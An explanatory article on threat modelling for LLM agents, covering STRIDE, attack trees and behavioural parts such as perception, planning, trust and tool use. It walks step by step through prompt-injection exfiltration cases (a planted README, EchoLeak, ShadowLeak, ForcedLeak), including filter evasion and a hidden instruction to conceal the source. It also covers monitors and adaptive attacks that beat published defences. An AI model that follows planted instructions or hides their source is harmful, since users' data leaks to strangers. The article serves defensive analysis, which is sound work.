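# Threat modelling for LLM agents: analysing planning, perception, trust and tool use

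## What are an LLM agent and a threat model?

Threat modelling is a structured search for what an attacker or an accident could make a system do. Engineers prefer to do it early, because a flaw costs less to fix in a design than in finished software. An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM), the kind of text-generating system behind chatbots, repeatedly chooses an action for a tool to carry out and reads the result. Businesses use agents to write software, handle customers' requests and process incoming email. Agents read text written by strangers and hold permissions granted by their owners, so threat modelling has to cover the model's choices as well as the code around it.

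### How an agent works

In *Building effective agents*, the AI developer Anthropic uses "agent" only for systems in which a language model directs its own steps and tool use. It calls a system a "workflow" if a programmer has fixed the sequence of steps in code. Agents suit tasks whose steps nobody can predict, and because the steps are unpredictable, nobody can list in advance everything an agent will do.

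Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. In the example, a user asks for an architecture diagram in the README, the file that introduces a software project to its readers. The work goes like this:

1. Codex assembles the context, meaning all the text and other input the model has before it when it chooses the next step. Here the context holds standing instructions, a description of each tool, the name of the working folder and the user's request.
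2. The model returns a tool call instead of an answer. The call names the shell tool, which runs commands on the user's computer, and supplies a command that prints the README.
3. Codex, which is ordinary code, runs the command. It then adds the call and the text of the file to the context.
4. Codex sends the longer context to the model, which can now request another call, for instance one that edits the file. The loop ends when the model returns a message for the user, such as a note that it has added the diagram.

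A single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. Codex sends the conversation back to the model at every step, so the owner's instructions, the user's request and the contents of files all reach the model in one sequence of text. Each message has a role, and Bolin lists the roles from highest to lowest priority: system, developer, user, assistant. The role indicates how much weight a message should have but does not enforce it. Whether the model respects the ranking depends on how its makers trained it.

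A tool is a function the agent can call to read data or change something outside the model. The model is given only the tool's name, a written description and a list of the arguments it takes. Common tools browse the web, run code, query databases, send email and make payments. Codex runs its own shell tool in a sandbox, a restricted environment with limited access to files and the network. The sandbox does not cover tools from other suppliers, which must enforce their own limits.

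Agents also need information that the user did not type. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a guide from a non-profit that publishes security advice, distinguishes short-term memory, which lasts for one session, from long-term memory, which the agent stores and can recall weeks later. Agents can also bring in documents through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026) explains that a retriever turns the query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, searches an index for the passages whose numbers are closest, and adds those passages to the context. Like the README, recalled notes and retrieved passages end up in the context beside the user's request.

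Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for discovering and calling tools offered by separate servers. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presented it as a replacement for the custom connection that each new data source used to require. In July 2026, the MCP project reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

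The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) describes hosts, clients and servers. The host is the application that the user runs, and it contains the agent. The host creates a separate client for each server, and each client connects only to its own server. One server might offer the files on a laptop, another a company database, another a service on the internet. Under the specification, a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers, and the host is responsible for consent and for enforcing security boundaries. These rules separate the servers but not their outputs once the host has gathered them into the context, where a sentence from an internet service can sit next to a record from the database.

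### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone supplies text that the model treats as an instruction, against the wishes of the people the agent works for. In direct prompt injection, the attacker enters the text through the agent's ordinary input, as when a customer tells a support agent to ignore its rules. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants the text in content that the agent reads while working, such as an email or a web page. The attacker then needs no access to the agent, because an innocent user's request leads the agent to the text.

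Dehghantanha describes a scenario similar to the README example. A user asks a coding assistant to find popular Python projects and set one up. The assistant downloads a project whose README contains a line telling AI systems to fetch and run a program from the attacker's website. If the model follows this instruction, the shell tool starts the attacker's program on the user's machine. The loop runs exactly as it did for the diagram, with the agent reading a file, adding it to the context and choosing the next call. Filters and training make this outcome less likely, but Dehghantanha considers them insufficient and advises operators to assume that the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it.

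### The four questions

Threat modelling is older than LLM agents, and its basic procedure applies to any system. Fifteen practitioners and researchers set out this procedure in the Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, which defines the practice as analysing representations of a system to highlight concerns about security and privacy. A guide from Tufts University dates the Manifesto to 2020 and traces its four questions to an earlier book by Adam Shostack, a security consultant and one of the fifteen.

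To answer "What are we working on?", the team describes the system. A course chapter from the University of Wisconsin–Madison lists users, active components, data and trust boundaries among the things to identify at this stage. For the README agent, the team would write down the agent program, the model, the shell tool, the project's files and the permissions under which commands run. The team might draw a diagram, but Shostack (2024) warns in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* against treating any one kind of diagram as compulsory.

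Asking "What can go wrong?" identifies the threats. One is an instruction planted in the README. Another, which involves no attacker, is the model misreading the request and overwriting a file the user needed.

Shostack lists four ways to respond to a risk when answering the question "What are we going to do about it?": mitigate it, eliminate it, accept it or transfer it. The owner of the README agent could mitigate the risk by requiring the user's approval for each command, or eliminate it by removing the shell tool, which would also make the agent much less useful. The owner could also accept the risk on a machine that holds nothing of value, or transfer part of it to an insurer.

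Shostack words the last question as "Did we do a good job?", while the Threat Modeling Manifesto has "Did we do a good enough job?" Shostack thinks the Manifesto's version suits organisations that are just starting but draws attention away from improvement over the years. He wants teams to look at evidence from outside the exercise, such as whether penetration tests and incident reports turn up fewer or milder problems than before.

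### Data-flow diagrams and STRIDE

For the description of the system, many teams draw a data-flow diagram, which shows a system's processes, data stores, outside parties and the data moving between them. Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, in *Threat Modeling*, a 2006 article on Microsoft's method, explain the notation. It has four element types:

- a process, which is a running program (a circle);
- a data store, such as a file or database (two parallel lines);
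- an external entity, meaning a person or system outside the team's control (a rectangle);
- a data flow, which is data in motion between the other elements (an arrow).

Security analysts add dotted lines to mark trust boundaries, where data or requests pass between parties or components that deserve different levels of trust.

A diagram of the README agent would show the user as an external entity, the agent program as a process and the project's files as a data store. Hernan and colleagues also say that every data store should have a writer and a reader, since the data must come from somewhere. Following this rule adds an outside contributor who can edit the README but whom the user's request never mentioned. A trust boundary belongs between that contributor and the files. The arrow from the files to the agent shows that text passes between them, but not whether the model will treat that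 text as an instruction.

Once analysts have the diagram, they need a way to look for threats that does not depend on what they happen to remember. The best-known aid is STRIDE, an acronym for six kinds of threat. Microsoft engineers Kohnfelder and Garg (1999) proposed it in an internal article, *The threats to our products*. The public could not read the article for more than a decade, according to Shostack + Associates' *20 Years of STRIDE*. The table pairs each kind of threat with the security property it violates, following Hernan and colleagues, and with an example from Kohnfelder and Garg.

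| Threat | Property it violates | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication: the system knows who its users are | A web page imitates a log-on screen and collects the user's password |
| Tampering | Integrity: only the right people change data, in the right ways | An intruder alters data on its way across a network |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation: nobody can act and later deny it | A user deletes sensitive files, and no log records who did it |
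| Information disclosure | Confidentiality: data reaches only the people it is meant for | An eavesdropper reads unencrypted network traffic |
| Denial of service | Availability: the system is ready when people need it | Hostile network packets crash a server |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation: users do only what the rules allow them | An ordinary user exploits a programming error to run code with an administrator's rights |

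The analysts then go through the diagram element by element. In Hernan and colleagues' 2006 scheme, a process is open to all six threats, a data store or data flow is open to three (tampering, information disclosure and denial of service), and an external entity is open to two (spoofing and repudiation). The number of combinations grows quickly. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) includes a diagram of a small company's system that reads customers' emails and writes market reports with the help of LLMs. The diagram has 10 processes, 7 data stores, 27 data flows and 2 external entities. Under this scheme, that makes 60 + 21 + 81 + 4, or 166, pairs of element and threat to consider.

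The six categories overlap. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE* points out that an attacker who elevates their privileges may go on to tamper with data, so one attack can belong to several categories. This does little harm if analysts use the categories as reminders and do not argue over where each attack belongs. A more serious weakness is that the method analyses each element separately. Hernan and colleagues concede that nobody can show that components which each resist a threat will still resist it in combination, and they add that threats often appear only when systems are joined. An LLM agent joins systems constantly, in an order that the model chooses as it runs.

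### Attack trees

An attack tree starts with a harmful outcome and breaks it into the steps that must all succeed and the alternative ways to achieve each. Schneier (1999), in *Attack Trees*, used the example of a safe. An attacker can open it by picking the lock, learning the combination, cutting through the metal or having sabotaged the installation. These alternatives form an OR node. To overhear the combination, the attacker must both listen in on a conversation and get the owner to say the numbers. These two steps form an AND node, which fails if either step fails. Schneier marked each step at the tips of the tree as possible or impossible and worked upwards, which left cutting the safe open and bribing the owner as the only two ways in.

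The planted README fits the same form:

- **The attacker's program runs on the user's machine** (AND: all four steps must succeed)
  - The attacker gets an instruction into a README (OR: any one of these is enough)
    - by publishing a project
    - by contributing a change to someone else's project
    - by taking over a maintainer's account
  - The agent reads that README
  - The model follows the instruction
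  - The shell tool runs the command without the user's approval

A defender can use the tree to see which protections would block the attack. Better protection for maintainers' accounts removes only one of three alternatives, so the attack is still possible. A reliable approval step before each command blocks the whole path, because the tree has no alternative to the step it blocks. Analysts can also compare attacks by assigning costs or probabilities to the steps.

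The idea of attack trees came from safety engineering, where fault trees trace a breakdown back to its possible causes. In their survey *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling*, Kordy, Piètre-Cambacédès and Schweitzer (2013) credit Weiss with the first version for security, the "threat logic trees" of 1991, and Amoroso with a similar proposal in 1994. Salter and co-authors introduced the name "attack tree" in 1998, although many writers attribute it to Schneier alone.

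### Scans, penetration tests and lists of attacks

People sometimes use "threat model" for other kinds of security work, which the definitions in Kohnfelder and Garg help to distinguish. A threat is any potential occurrence, malicious or otherwise, that could have an undesirable effect on the system. A vulnerability is the characteristic that makes the occurrence possible, and an attack is what an intruder does to exploit that vulnerability.

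A vulnerability scan is an automated search for known weaknesses in code or running machines, such as a software library that lacks a security update. In a penetration test, people attack the system with the owner's permission and report how far they got. Both need existing code or a running system, whereas a team can model threats from a sketch. Shostack + Associates' *Threat Modeling* adds that starting from the architecture lets the team concentrate on the systems that matter most, while penetration tests tend to turn up "random" issues. A list of known attacks, such as OWASP's Top 10 for LLM applications, helps answer "What can go wrong?", but somebody still has to work out which entries apply to a given agent and by what route.

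For the coding assistant with the poisoned README, a scan for outdated libraries could find nothing. A penetration tester would find the problem only if they thought to plant text in a project that the assistant was likely to download. The list would supply the term "indirect prompt injection". The owner needs a threat model of that particular system to learn that a stranger's README leads to a shell with the user's permissions, with no approval step in between.

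## Why divide an agent by behaviour, and into which parts?

In June 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security published an attack called EchoLeak on Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions from their organisation's email, files and chats. An outsider could obtain confidential data by sending an employee a single email, and the employee did not have to open it or click on anything. Microsoft had put protections at several points along the route, and the attack got past all of them. EchoLeak is now a common example in arguments for analysing an agent by what it does as well as by its software diagram.

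### From an unread email to an image address

Copilot uses retrieval-augmented generation, drawing on the mailbox, files and chats that the employee may read. Outsiders cannot put questions to Copilot, but they can write to a mailbox that it searches. The head of the research team, Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes the attack, which runs as follows:

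1. The attacker sends a long email, worded as business instructions for its human reader. Microsoft had a classifier to stop prompt injections before they reached the model. The email never mentions AI or Copilot, and the classifier lets it through.
2. The email waits in the mailbox. It repeats the same instructions under many headings, such as a guide to onboarding and a list of common HR questions, so that some passage will resemble whatever the employee later asks about.
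3. The employee asks Copilot about one of these subjects. The search adds the attacker's passage to the context, beside internal documents and the earlier conversation.
4. The passage contains an instruction to take the most sensitive information in the context and build it into a web address. The model does so, and writes the address into its answer as the location of an image.
5. A filter removes links to outside sites from Copilot's answers. It recognises the usual way of writing a link in Markdown, a simple formatting language, but misses a variant that puts the address on a separate line. The attacker's instructions produce the variant.
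6. The employee's browser loads images automatically, though only from a list of approved domains. The attacker's site is not on the list. Microsoft Teams is, and one of its services fetches any page whose address it receives, so the image address points to that service and names the attacker's page.
7. The Teams service requests the attacker's page. The confidential text is part of the address, so it ends up in the log of the attacker's server.

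The attacker also included a line forbidding mentioning the email, supposedly for compliance reasons. The employee would have seen at most a broken image.

Aim reported the attack to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed the vulnerability on its own servers in May, according to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study that used public material and did not reproduce the attack. Microsoft had no evidence that anyone had used the attack against customers. The public catalogue of vulnerabilities lists it as CVE-2025-32711. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) records that Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5.

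Copilot was barely an agent in this attack. It could search and answer, but Reddy and Gujral note that it could not send email. The data still leaked because a browser acted on what the model wrote.

### How each component passes

*Threat modeling agentic AI* (Schneider, 2026) describes a hypothetical STRIDE review of an assistant like Copilot, one component at a time. Access to the mailbox requires authentication, and the mail system partly validates senders. The retrieval component parses and filters what it finds. Only authorised users can reach the model, which holds no user privileges directly. The tool connectors work from an approved list and check permissions. All four components pass the review, but an attack like EchoLeak still succeeds.

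The classifier and the link filter both let through what Microsoft had built them to stop, and the list of approved domains included one that would forward a request anywhere. The link filter missed a valid form of Markdown, which is an ordinary programming mistake. Ravia counts the way round the domain list as a "traditional" vulnerability, and Reddy and Gujral match it to a known class of web weakness in which an attacker gets a server to make requests on their behalf. Fixing either mistake would have closed this particular route, so Schneider goes too far in *Every Component Passed Review* by telling a conference audience that what went wrong "wasn't a bug".

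But it would not have removed the underlying problem. The classifier checks for text that resembles an attack on an AI system, and the browser's list specifies which domains a page may contact. Neither check addresses whether a stranger's text can determine where an employee's data goes, a problem that does not lie in any single component.

### The case against reviewing one component at a time

Schneider argues that component reviews treat attacks as isolated events, while attackers run them as campaigns that build on earlier steps. The EchoLeak attack works only if a search puts the attacker's email next to confidential documents and a browser then displays the model's answer. Schneider adds that STRIDE has no category for an attacker's intention that is stored in text and takes effect later.

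Ordinary software is also vulnerable to multi-step attacks, but agents are more exposed because the model determines the control flow, or order of operations, at run time. OWASP lists this run-time control as a fundamental aspect of an agent's autonomy. A diagram of an agent therefore shows which tools are available, but not which tools will pass data to which others.

*When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) makes the same point by comparing agents with microservices, small programs that call one another through fixed interfaces. A microservice keeps its logic apart from the data it processes, but an agent chooses its tools according to the content of its context, so a document can redirect it without crossing any authentication boundary. An agent's permissions are also vaguer, because much of what it may do is written in ordinary language, in its standing instructions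 and the user's request, whereas a microservice presents credentials that list the operations it may perform.

The other difficulty is that instructions and data share one channel. Databases had a similar weakness, SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form meant for names or dates. Programmers controlled it by sending the command and the values separately, as the security company Snyk notes in *Why Threat Modeling is the Best Defense for AI Agents* (2026). Language models have no equivalent separation or, in Schneider's words, "no privileged instruction port".

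*Taking Maestro in Stride* (2026), by the security-testing firm Bishop Fox, argues that an agent is a process, a data store, a data flow and an actor at once, which is a problem for the notation. Copilot fits this description reasonably well, since it runs as a program, holds passages in its context, carries text from the mailbox to the browser and reads files with an employee's rights. The overlap affects the trust boundaries more than the six STRIDE categories, because a process is already open to all six in Hernan and colleagues' scheme. An analyst has to put the agent on one side of each dotted line, yet the same agent may be a trusted insider to the database and a possible attacker to the system that approves payments. Bishop Fox reports that some organisations now start by treating their own agents as insider threats.

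### The case for STRIDE

Schneider concludes, more mildly than his criticism suggests, that an attack like EchoLeak looks compliant if the analyst applies STRIDE to each component, but not if the analyst applies it to the attack path. The categories fit when the analyst considers the whole path. An outsider with no account gains the use of an employee's right to read files, which is elevation of privilege. The data reaches someone it was not meant for, which is information disclosure. The instruction to leave the email out of the answer hides who caused the leak, which comes close to repudiation. Reddy and Gujral reach similar labels by a different approach, describing the attack as privilege escalation and the concealment as a failure of logging and monitoring.

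Data-flow diagrams also remain useful. Schneider's method starts with the analyst drawing the components, the data flows between them and the trust boundaries. Bishop Fox's worked example also uses diagrams with trust boundaries, and Reddy and Gujral tell engineers to map data flows. A careful diagram would have helped with Copilot. Hernan and colleagues' rule that every data store needs a writer requires the analyst to add outside senders next to the mailbox, and EchoLeak begins with an outside sender. Schneider presents his method as an addition to traditional threat modelling and still recommends STRIDE for the parts of a system that behave like ordinary components.

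Some agents may need only a conventional threat model. Bishop Fox describes a travel-booking assistant that only looks up approved vendors and employees' travel profiles in an internal database. A conventional program doing the same job would face materially the same threats, so STRIDE is enough. When the assistant can also call outside vendors' systems and read company policies and approvals, Bishop Fox adds a second framework that divides AI systems into layers, and advises teams to use both.

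Ravia describes EchoLeak as the first attack of its kind on a major AI application, but the programmer Willison (2025) replied that it was an extended variant of attacks already seen in "a dozen different products", all of which combine private data, malicious text and a way to send the data out. An analyst who knew that pattern could have looked for it in Copilot with any method. Schneider's review with its four ticks is an illustration by someone who teaches the alternative, and only experiments on threat-modelling methods can show how often working analysts miss such a path.

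STRIDE's categories can describe an attack, but the analyst also has to follow text and permissions from one part of the agent to the next, and so needs a list of parts that makes this possible.

### Why behaviour makes a useful list

A second attack shows why such a list should not depend on particular software. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* discusses ShadowLeak alongside EchoLeak. ShadowLeak worked against ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user had connected it to Gmail. The attacker sent an email containing instructions the user could not see, which told the agent to find sensitive data in the inbox and visit a web address carrying that data. The agent made the request itself, from the provider's servers, so the leak might leave no trace in the user's browser or in a company's monitoring software on its computers. Researchers reported the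 flaw in June 2025, and the provider fixed it in early August.

ShadowLeak involves different components from EchoLeak, as it needs no Teams service, no mistake in a link filter and no image. But the system's behaviour is almost the same in both attacks. It reads a stranger's text, treats it as an instruction, can access private data and can cause a request to an outside server. An analyst who had learned from EchoLeak only to check Markdown filters would have missed ShadowLeak.

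### The published decompositions

Snyk gives planning, perception, trust and tool usage as examples of "behavioral components". It then analyses a sample agent that investigates failed software builds, looking at where context turns into a command, where data comes from and goes, and what authority the agent holds. Snyk sells a threat-modelling product, so it has a commercial interest in the claim that scanners miss these problems, but the four parts do not depend on that claim.

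Google's *Focus on Agents* extends the risk map of its Secure AI Framework (SAIF) to agents. The map starts with the application and perception, which collect the user's instructions and other material, such as a document the user has just opened. The reasoning core turns these into a plan. Orchestration covers memory, tools, retrieved content and any auxiliary models, such as safety classifiers. The last part, response rendering, formats the agent's output for display in the user's application. Google names data theft as a danger at this stage, and elsewhere on the map it mentions Markdown images as a way to leak data.

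OWASP lists an agent's core capabilities as planning and reasoning, memory, and action and tool use. Schneider divides an agent into five zones: input surfaces, planning and reasoning, tool execution, memory and state, and communication between agents. He describes the zones as an aid for tracing attacks, to be used alongside existing lists of threats.

Academic surveys from 2026 mostly divide agents into similar parts. Forough and colleagues use perception, planning, memory, action and coordination. *From Thinker to Society* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses perception, a "brain", memory and action. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) reviews 66 studies and separates the agent's goal and current state from its reasoning, because an attacker who changes the goal can misdirect reasoning that is otherwise sound. *A Systematic Survey of Security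 Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) lists six components, including the foundation model and the surrounding infrastructure.

| Source | What comes in | How it decides | What it remembers | What it does | Where trust appears | Other parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snyk | Perception | Planning | – | Tool usage | As a part of its own | – |
| Google | Application and perception | Reasoning core | Memory and retrieved content, under orchestration | Tools, under orchestration | As a task of perception: telling commands from data | Auxiliary models; response rendering |
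| OWASP | – | Planning and reasoning | Memory | Action and tool use | Outside the list of capabilities | – |
| Schneider | Input surfaces | Planning and reasoning | Memory and state | Tool execution | As a trust level for each zone | Communication between agents |
| Forough and colleagues | Perception | Planning | Memory | Action | As boundaries around protected hardware | Coordination |
| Zhang and colleagues | Perception | Brain | Memory | Action | As a weak point in perception | – |
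| Baek and colleagues | – | Goal and state; reasoning and planning | Memory and knowledge | Action and tools | As a separate list of boundaries | – |
| Chu | – | Foundation model; planning and reasoning | Memory system | Tool execution | As something each layer takes for granted | Interface between agents; infrastructure |

Every scheme has a part for deciding and a part for acting. The differences between schemes matter mostly in borderline cases such as EchoLeak, where the request that carried the data out was not a tool call by the model. Google's map covers that request under response rendering. With a shorter list, the request fits no category unless the analyst counts as tool use anything that acts on the model's output, including the page that displays it.

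### Trust as a relation

Perception, planning and tool use are things an agent does, whereas trust is a relation between two parties for a particular purpose. It was reasonable for Copilot to accept an outside email as text to summarise but not as an instruction, so a single trust rating for the email would be wrong for one of those uses.

Baek and colleagues describe a threat as T = ⟨S, B, P, A⟩, where S is the part of the agent affected, B is the boundary the attack crosses, P is the security property it violates, and A is the type of agent on which researchers have tested it. EchoLeak, for example, affects reasoning and planning (S), crosses the boundary between the agent and its environment (B), and violates confidentiality (P). Because B and S are separate, an analyst can record that an attack entered in one place and did its damage in another. The notation leaves out the order of events,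 so an analyst can use it to classify EchoLeak but not to trace the steps of the attack.

Chu ranks by trust the parties whose instructions an agent should follow, with the developer first, then the operator, the user and, last, the environment. Chu argues that most agents in practice treat input from the environment as if it ranked high. The mistake happens at a handover, when a tool's output enters the context without a mark showing how far the model should rely on it. Schneider likewise treats every handover between zones as a trust boundary. Zhang and colleagues warn that studies organised by component tend to examine each one in isolation, although the most dangerous threats often arise where components meet, as when a faulty retrieval misleads the planner.

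Listing trust as a component, as Snyk does, is still useful because a team may forget a question that has no heading. But the analyst has to examine trust at every handover, since it is not confined to one place, and establish what the receiving part treats the content as.

Chu also offers a formal argument for keeping the parts separate. If a defence reads only the inputs of one layer, and an attack places its harmful content only in another, the defence receives the same inputs whether or not the attack takes place. Adding the defence therefore does not change the chance of detection. The proof is sound, but the result depends heavily on the assumption that the harmful content stays out of the layer being checked. In EchoLeak, the attacker's text passed through the mailbox, the context and, in altered form, the answer, so several defences had a chance to catch it. The result is a good reason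 not to rely on a single filter, but it has little bearing on attacks that cross from one part to another.

### Where memory fits

Snyk's four parts do not include memory, while every other row of the table has a place for it. One way to fit memory into Snyk's parts is to count recalling a note as perception, because the note enters the context like any other text, and saving a note as tool use, because the agent changes something outside the model.

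Dividing an agent into four parts works for a single session but can hide how one session affects a later one. Schneider gives the example of a summary that an agent writes for one user on Tuesday and reads back for another on Friday. The agent's perception on Friday depends on whoever influenced its tool use on Tuesday, but an analyst who looks at either session alone won't see the connection. The analyst can keep to four parts as long as each memory store has its own entry, listing everyone whose words can end up in it.

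### Behaviours are not boxes

OWASP warns that an agent's capabilities are not standalone, deployable components unless someone designs them that way. Making each capability a separate service adds a lot of complexity, and most developers build them all into the same software. Chu likewise says that his layers are a way to work out where security controls belong and need not be physically separate.

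The README agent, for example, has no separate "perception module" for a team to protect. Its perception includes the shell command that prints the file and the code that adds the text to the context. Its planning takes place in the model, which may run on another company's servers. The shell tool serves both perception and tool use, because the agent uses it both to read files and to change them.

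Analysts therefore need both the behavioural parts, to help them find threats, and the software diagram, to see where controls can go. For EchoLeak, stopping outsiders' text from steering the plan is a sensible aim, but engineers need specific changes they can make to the software. They can change the retrieval code to leave out external email unless the user asks for it, or tighten the list of domains from which the page may load images. Reddy and Gujral suggest both. In their theoretical comparison of defences, a strict domain list stops the automatic leak, but separating outside text from the rest of the context is not enough on its own.

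### The record for each component

The analyst can bring the two views together in a short record for each part of the agent, with four entries: who can write to it, what it decides, what it passes on, and with what authority. The entries cover much the same ground as Snyk's three concerns and Schneider's advice to list, for every agent, what it can touch and which privileges it has. For Copilot as it stood before the fix, the record might look like this:

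| Part | Who can write to it | What it decides | What it passes on | With what authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception: search of mailbox, files and chats | Colleagues, and anyone who can email the employee | Which passages are relevant to the question | Internal and external passages, to the model | The employee's right to read |
| Planning: the language model | Everyone whose text reaches the context | Which text to follow, and what to put in the answer | An answer that may contain web addresses, to the link filter and the chat page | None directly; other software acts on what it writes |
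| Tool use: the chat page in the browser | The model, through its answer | Which images to load | The full image address, to any approved domain | Permission to contact the approved domains |
| Tool use: the Teams service | Anyone who can get a browser to request its address | Whether to fetch the page named in the address | A request containing that address, to an outside server | Its own access to the internet |

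No row is alarming by itself, since a mailbox has to accept mail from strangers and a service that fetches outside pages has to contact outside servers. The analyst looks across the rows for a person in the second column whose text can reach an authority in the last column that they lack. Here, the sender of an email can reach the employee's right to read in the first row and an internet connection in the last row. If the organisation later connects Copilot to a customer database or a shared calendar, the analyst adds a row and checks who else can now write to the context.

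## How does hostile content enter through perception and memory?

Perception covers every channel through which content enters the agent's context. In the record for Copilot, one row combined colleagues' documents with email from strangers because the same search returned both. A full inventory has a separate row for each channel and records who originally wrote the text, often someone other than the owner of the system that delivers it.

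### An inventory of inputs

Schneider lists user prompts, emails, retrieved documents, responses from outside services and tool descriptions as inputs that can carry hostile content, and advises analysts to trust none of them by default. The other such inputs are images and stored memory.

| Channel | Who can write to it | What a team may miss |
|---|---|---|
| User's text | The user | Text that the user pastes or forwards from someone else |
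| Email | Anyone who has the address | Messages that nobody has opened |
| Web pages | The site's owner | Comments and reviews by visitors |
| Retrieved documents | Everyone who can add to or edit the collection | Outside feeds and users' uploads |
| Tool results | Whoever wrote the records that the tool returns | Public forms that feed an internal database |
| Tool descriptions | The supplier of the tool | Changes after the owner has approved the tool |
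| Images and screenshots | Whoever controls anything visible in them | Text inside a picture, which a text filter does not read |
| Stored memory | Everyone whose text was in the context when the agent saved the note | Notes from other sessions or other users |

An attacker can get hostile content even into the user's own text, as an example from Snyk shows. A developer asks an agent to find out why a software build failed. The attacker has submitted a code change whose description asks for every password and key in the build logs. The developer's message quotes that description, so the attacker's words reach the agent as part of the user's request. Software that records only who sent the message would attribute those words to the developer.

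### From a public form to an internal agent

Salesforce's Agentforce is a platform for building agents that work with a company's customer records. Noma Security's *ForcedLeak* (2025) describes how a stranger could extract those records through a form on the company's website. The form, part of a feature called Web-to-Lead, saves each submission in the customer database as a "lead", or potential customer. Most of its fields hold only 40 or 80 characters, but the description field holds 42,000.

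Noma's researchers put four numbered requests in that field. The first three were for the number of leads the company had, the colour that red and yellow make, and the leads' email addresses. The fourth was for an image whose web address contained the answer to the third. The researchers had used the colour question earlier to check that the agent would answer questions unrelated to sales.

The text then stayed in the database until an employee asked the agent to check this lead, answer the lead's questions and draft an email with the results. The agent fetched the record, looked up the email addresses and wrote the image URL into its reply. As in EchoLeak, the page loaded images only from approved domains. One domain on Salesforce's list had expired, and Noma had bought it for $5, so the request for the image sent the email addresses to Noma's server.

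Noma wrote the employee's request as well as the attack, so the demonstration does not show how often employees make such requests. The wording is plausible, though, and it makes the agent's mistake harder to define. The employee had told the agent to answer the lead's questions, and the attacker had phrased the theft as questions. The text also came from the company's own database, so a label naming the database as the source would have made the attacker's words look internal.

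The Hacker News (2025) reported that the flaw had a severity of 9.4 out of 10 and affected any organisation using Agentforce with the form enabled. Noma reported it on 28 July 2025 and published it on 25 September. Salesforce took back the expired domain and, a spokesperson told Salesforce Ben, released patches that stop agents from sending output to untrusted addresses. Both measures block routes for sending data out, but strangers can still write to the database. Noma advises customers to check form submissions and search existing leads for suspicious ones.

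Willison calls ForcedLeak a "classic" bug of its type, and the way the data got out was indeed already familiar. That description is more accurate than the one from Noma, which sells security for AI agents and calls the bug "an entirely new attack surface". The case is more useful as a lesson in tracing an input back past the database to the form it came from.

### Instructions and data in one channel

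*What Guides the Agent?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) represents an agent's decision as y = F(q, C), where q is the user's request, C is outside content, and y is the tool call that the model F produces. The model weighs both q and C using an operation called attention as it generates the call, and nothing in that operation ensures that only q determines the action. In one successful attack plotted in the paper, attention peaks on the planted instruction as well as on the user's request and the tool's name.

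A useful agent has to let outside content influence it, so making the model ignore that content would not solve the problem. A coding assistant that sets up a project is supposed to follow the installation steps in the README, and an attacker can plant a line that looks just like one of those steps. The planted line differs from a real step in who wrote it and whether the user meant to allow it, but the model may not be able to tell either from the wording.

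Software must judge whether a retrieved sentence is a command or background information, and it will sometimes be wrong. Snyk contrasts this with conventional checks that have a definite answer, such as whether a log-in token is valid. It also cites a warning from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that language models cannot reliably tell instructions from data.

Developers can mark the source of content, for example by putting special characters around text from outside. The mark gives the model information that the wording lacks, and it helps people who later investigate an incident. But the model can ignore the mark, just as it can ignore a message's role. Marks are more reliable when ordinary code reads them and refuses an action, as in systems that enforce information-flow labels.

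Gao and colleagues built a monitor, AttnLocate, that makes this kind of check. It uses attention patterns to find the passage τ that guided a tool call, then looks up the passage's supplier, ρ(τ). It flags the call as malicious if

Π(ρ(τ)) < R_y

where Π is the authority that the owner's policy gives each supplier, and R_y is the minimum authority the call requires. The test is whether the supplier may give such an instruction, however harmless the instruction sounds.

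AttnLocate caught 93.4% of unauthorised calls and wrongly flagged 6.7% of legitimate ones. The monitor needs access to the model's internal attention values, which companies that use a model through an API do not normally have. The evaluation used two existing collections of attacks, and defences that do well on existing attacks have a poor record against new ones.

### Attackers who adapt

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences. The original papers for most of these defences reported attack success rates near zero. Ten of the defences address prompt injection, and two address jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker and tries to obtain forbidden output.

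The attacker repeatedly proposes a text, scores the defended system's response and uses the most promising attempts to write better ones. In the search version, one language model wrote the variants and another rated the results from 1 to 10. In the reinforcement-learning version, training updated the attacking model according to its scores. More than 500 people also attacked some of the defences in a competition with $20,000 in prizes.

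Most of the prompt-injection tests used AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks for agents with tools. The table gives the results of the automated attacks.

| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Markers separate trusted text from untrusted text | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | The user's request appears again after the outside text | Above 95% |
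| StruQ | Training on examples of attacks | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Training on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A separate model classifies text as safe or unsafe | Above 90% for each |
| PIGuard | A separate model classifies text as safe or unsafe | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | A detector model must repeat a secret key despite the outside text | Every case tested |
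| MELON | A second run with a dummy request shows whether the same tool calls recur | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

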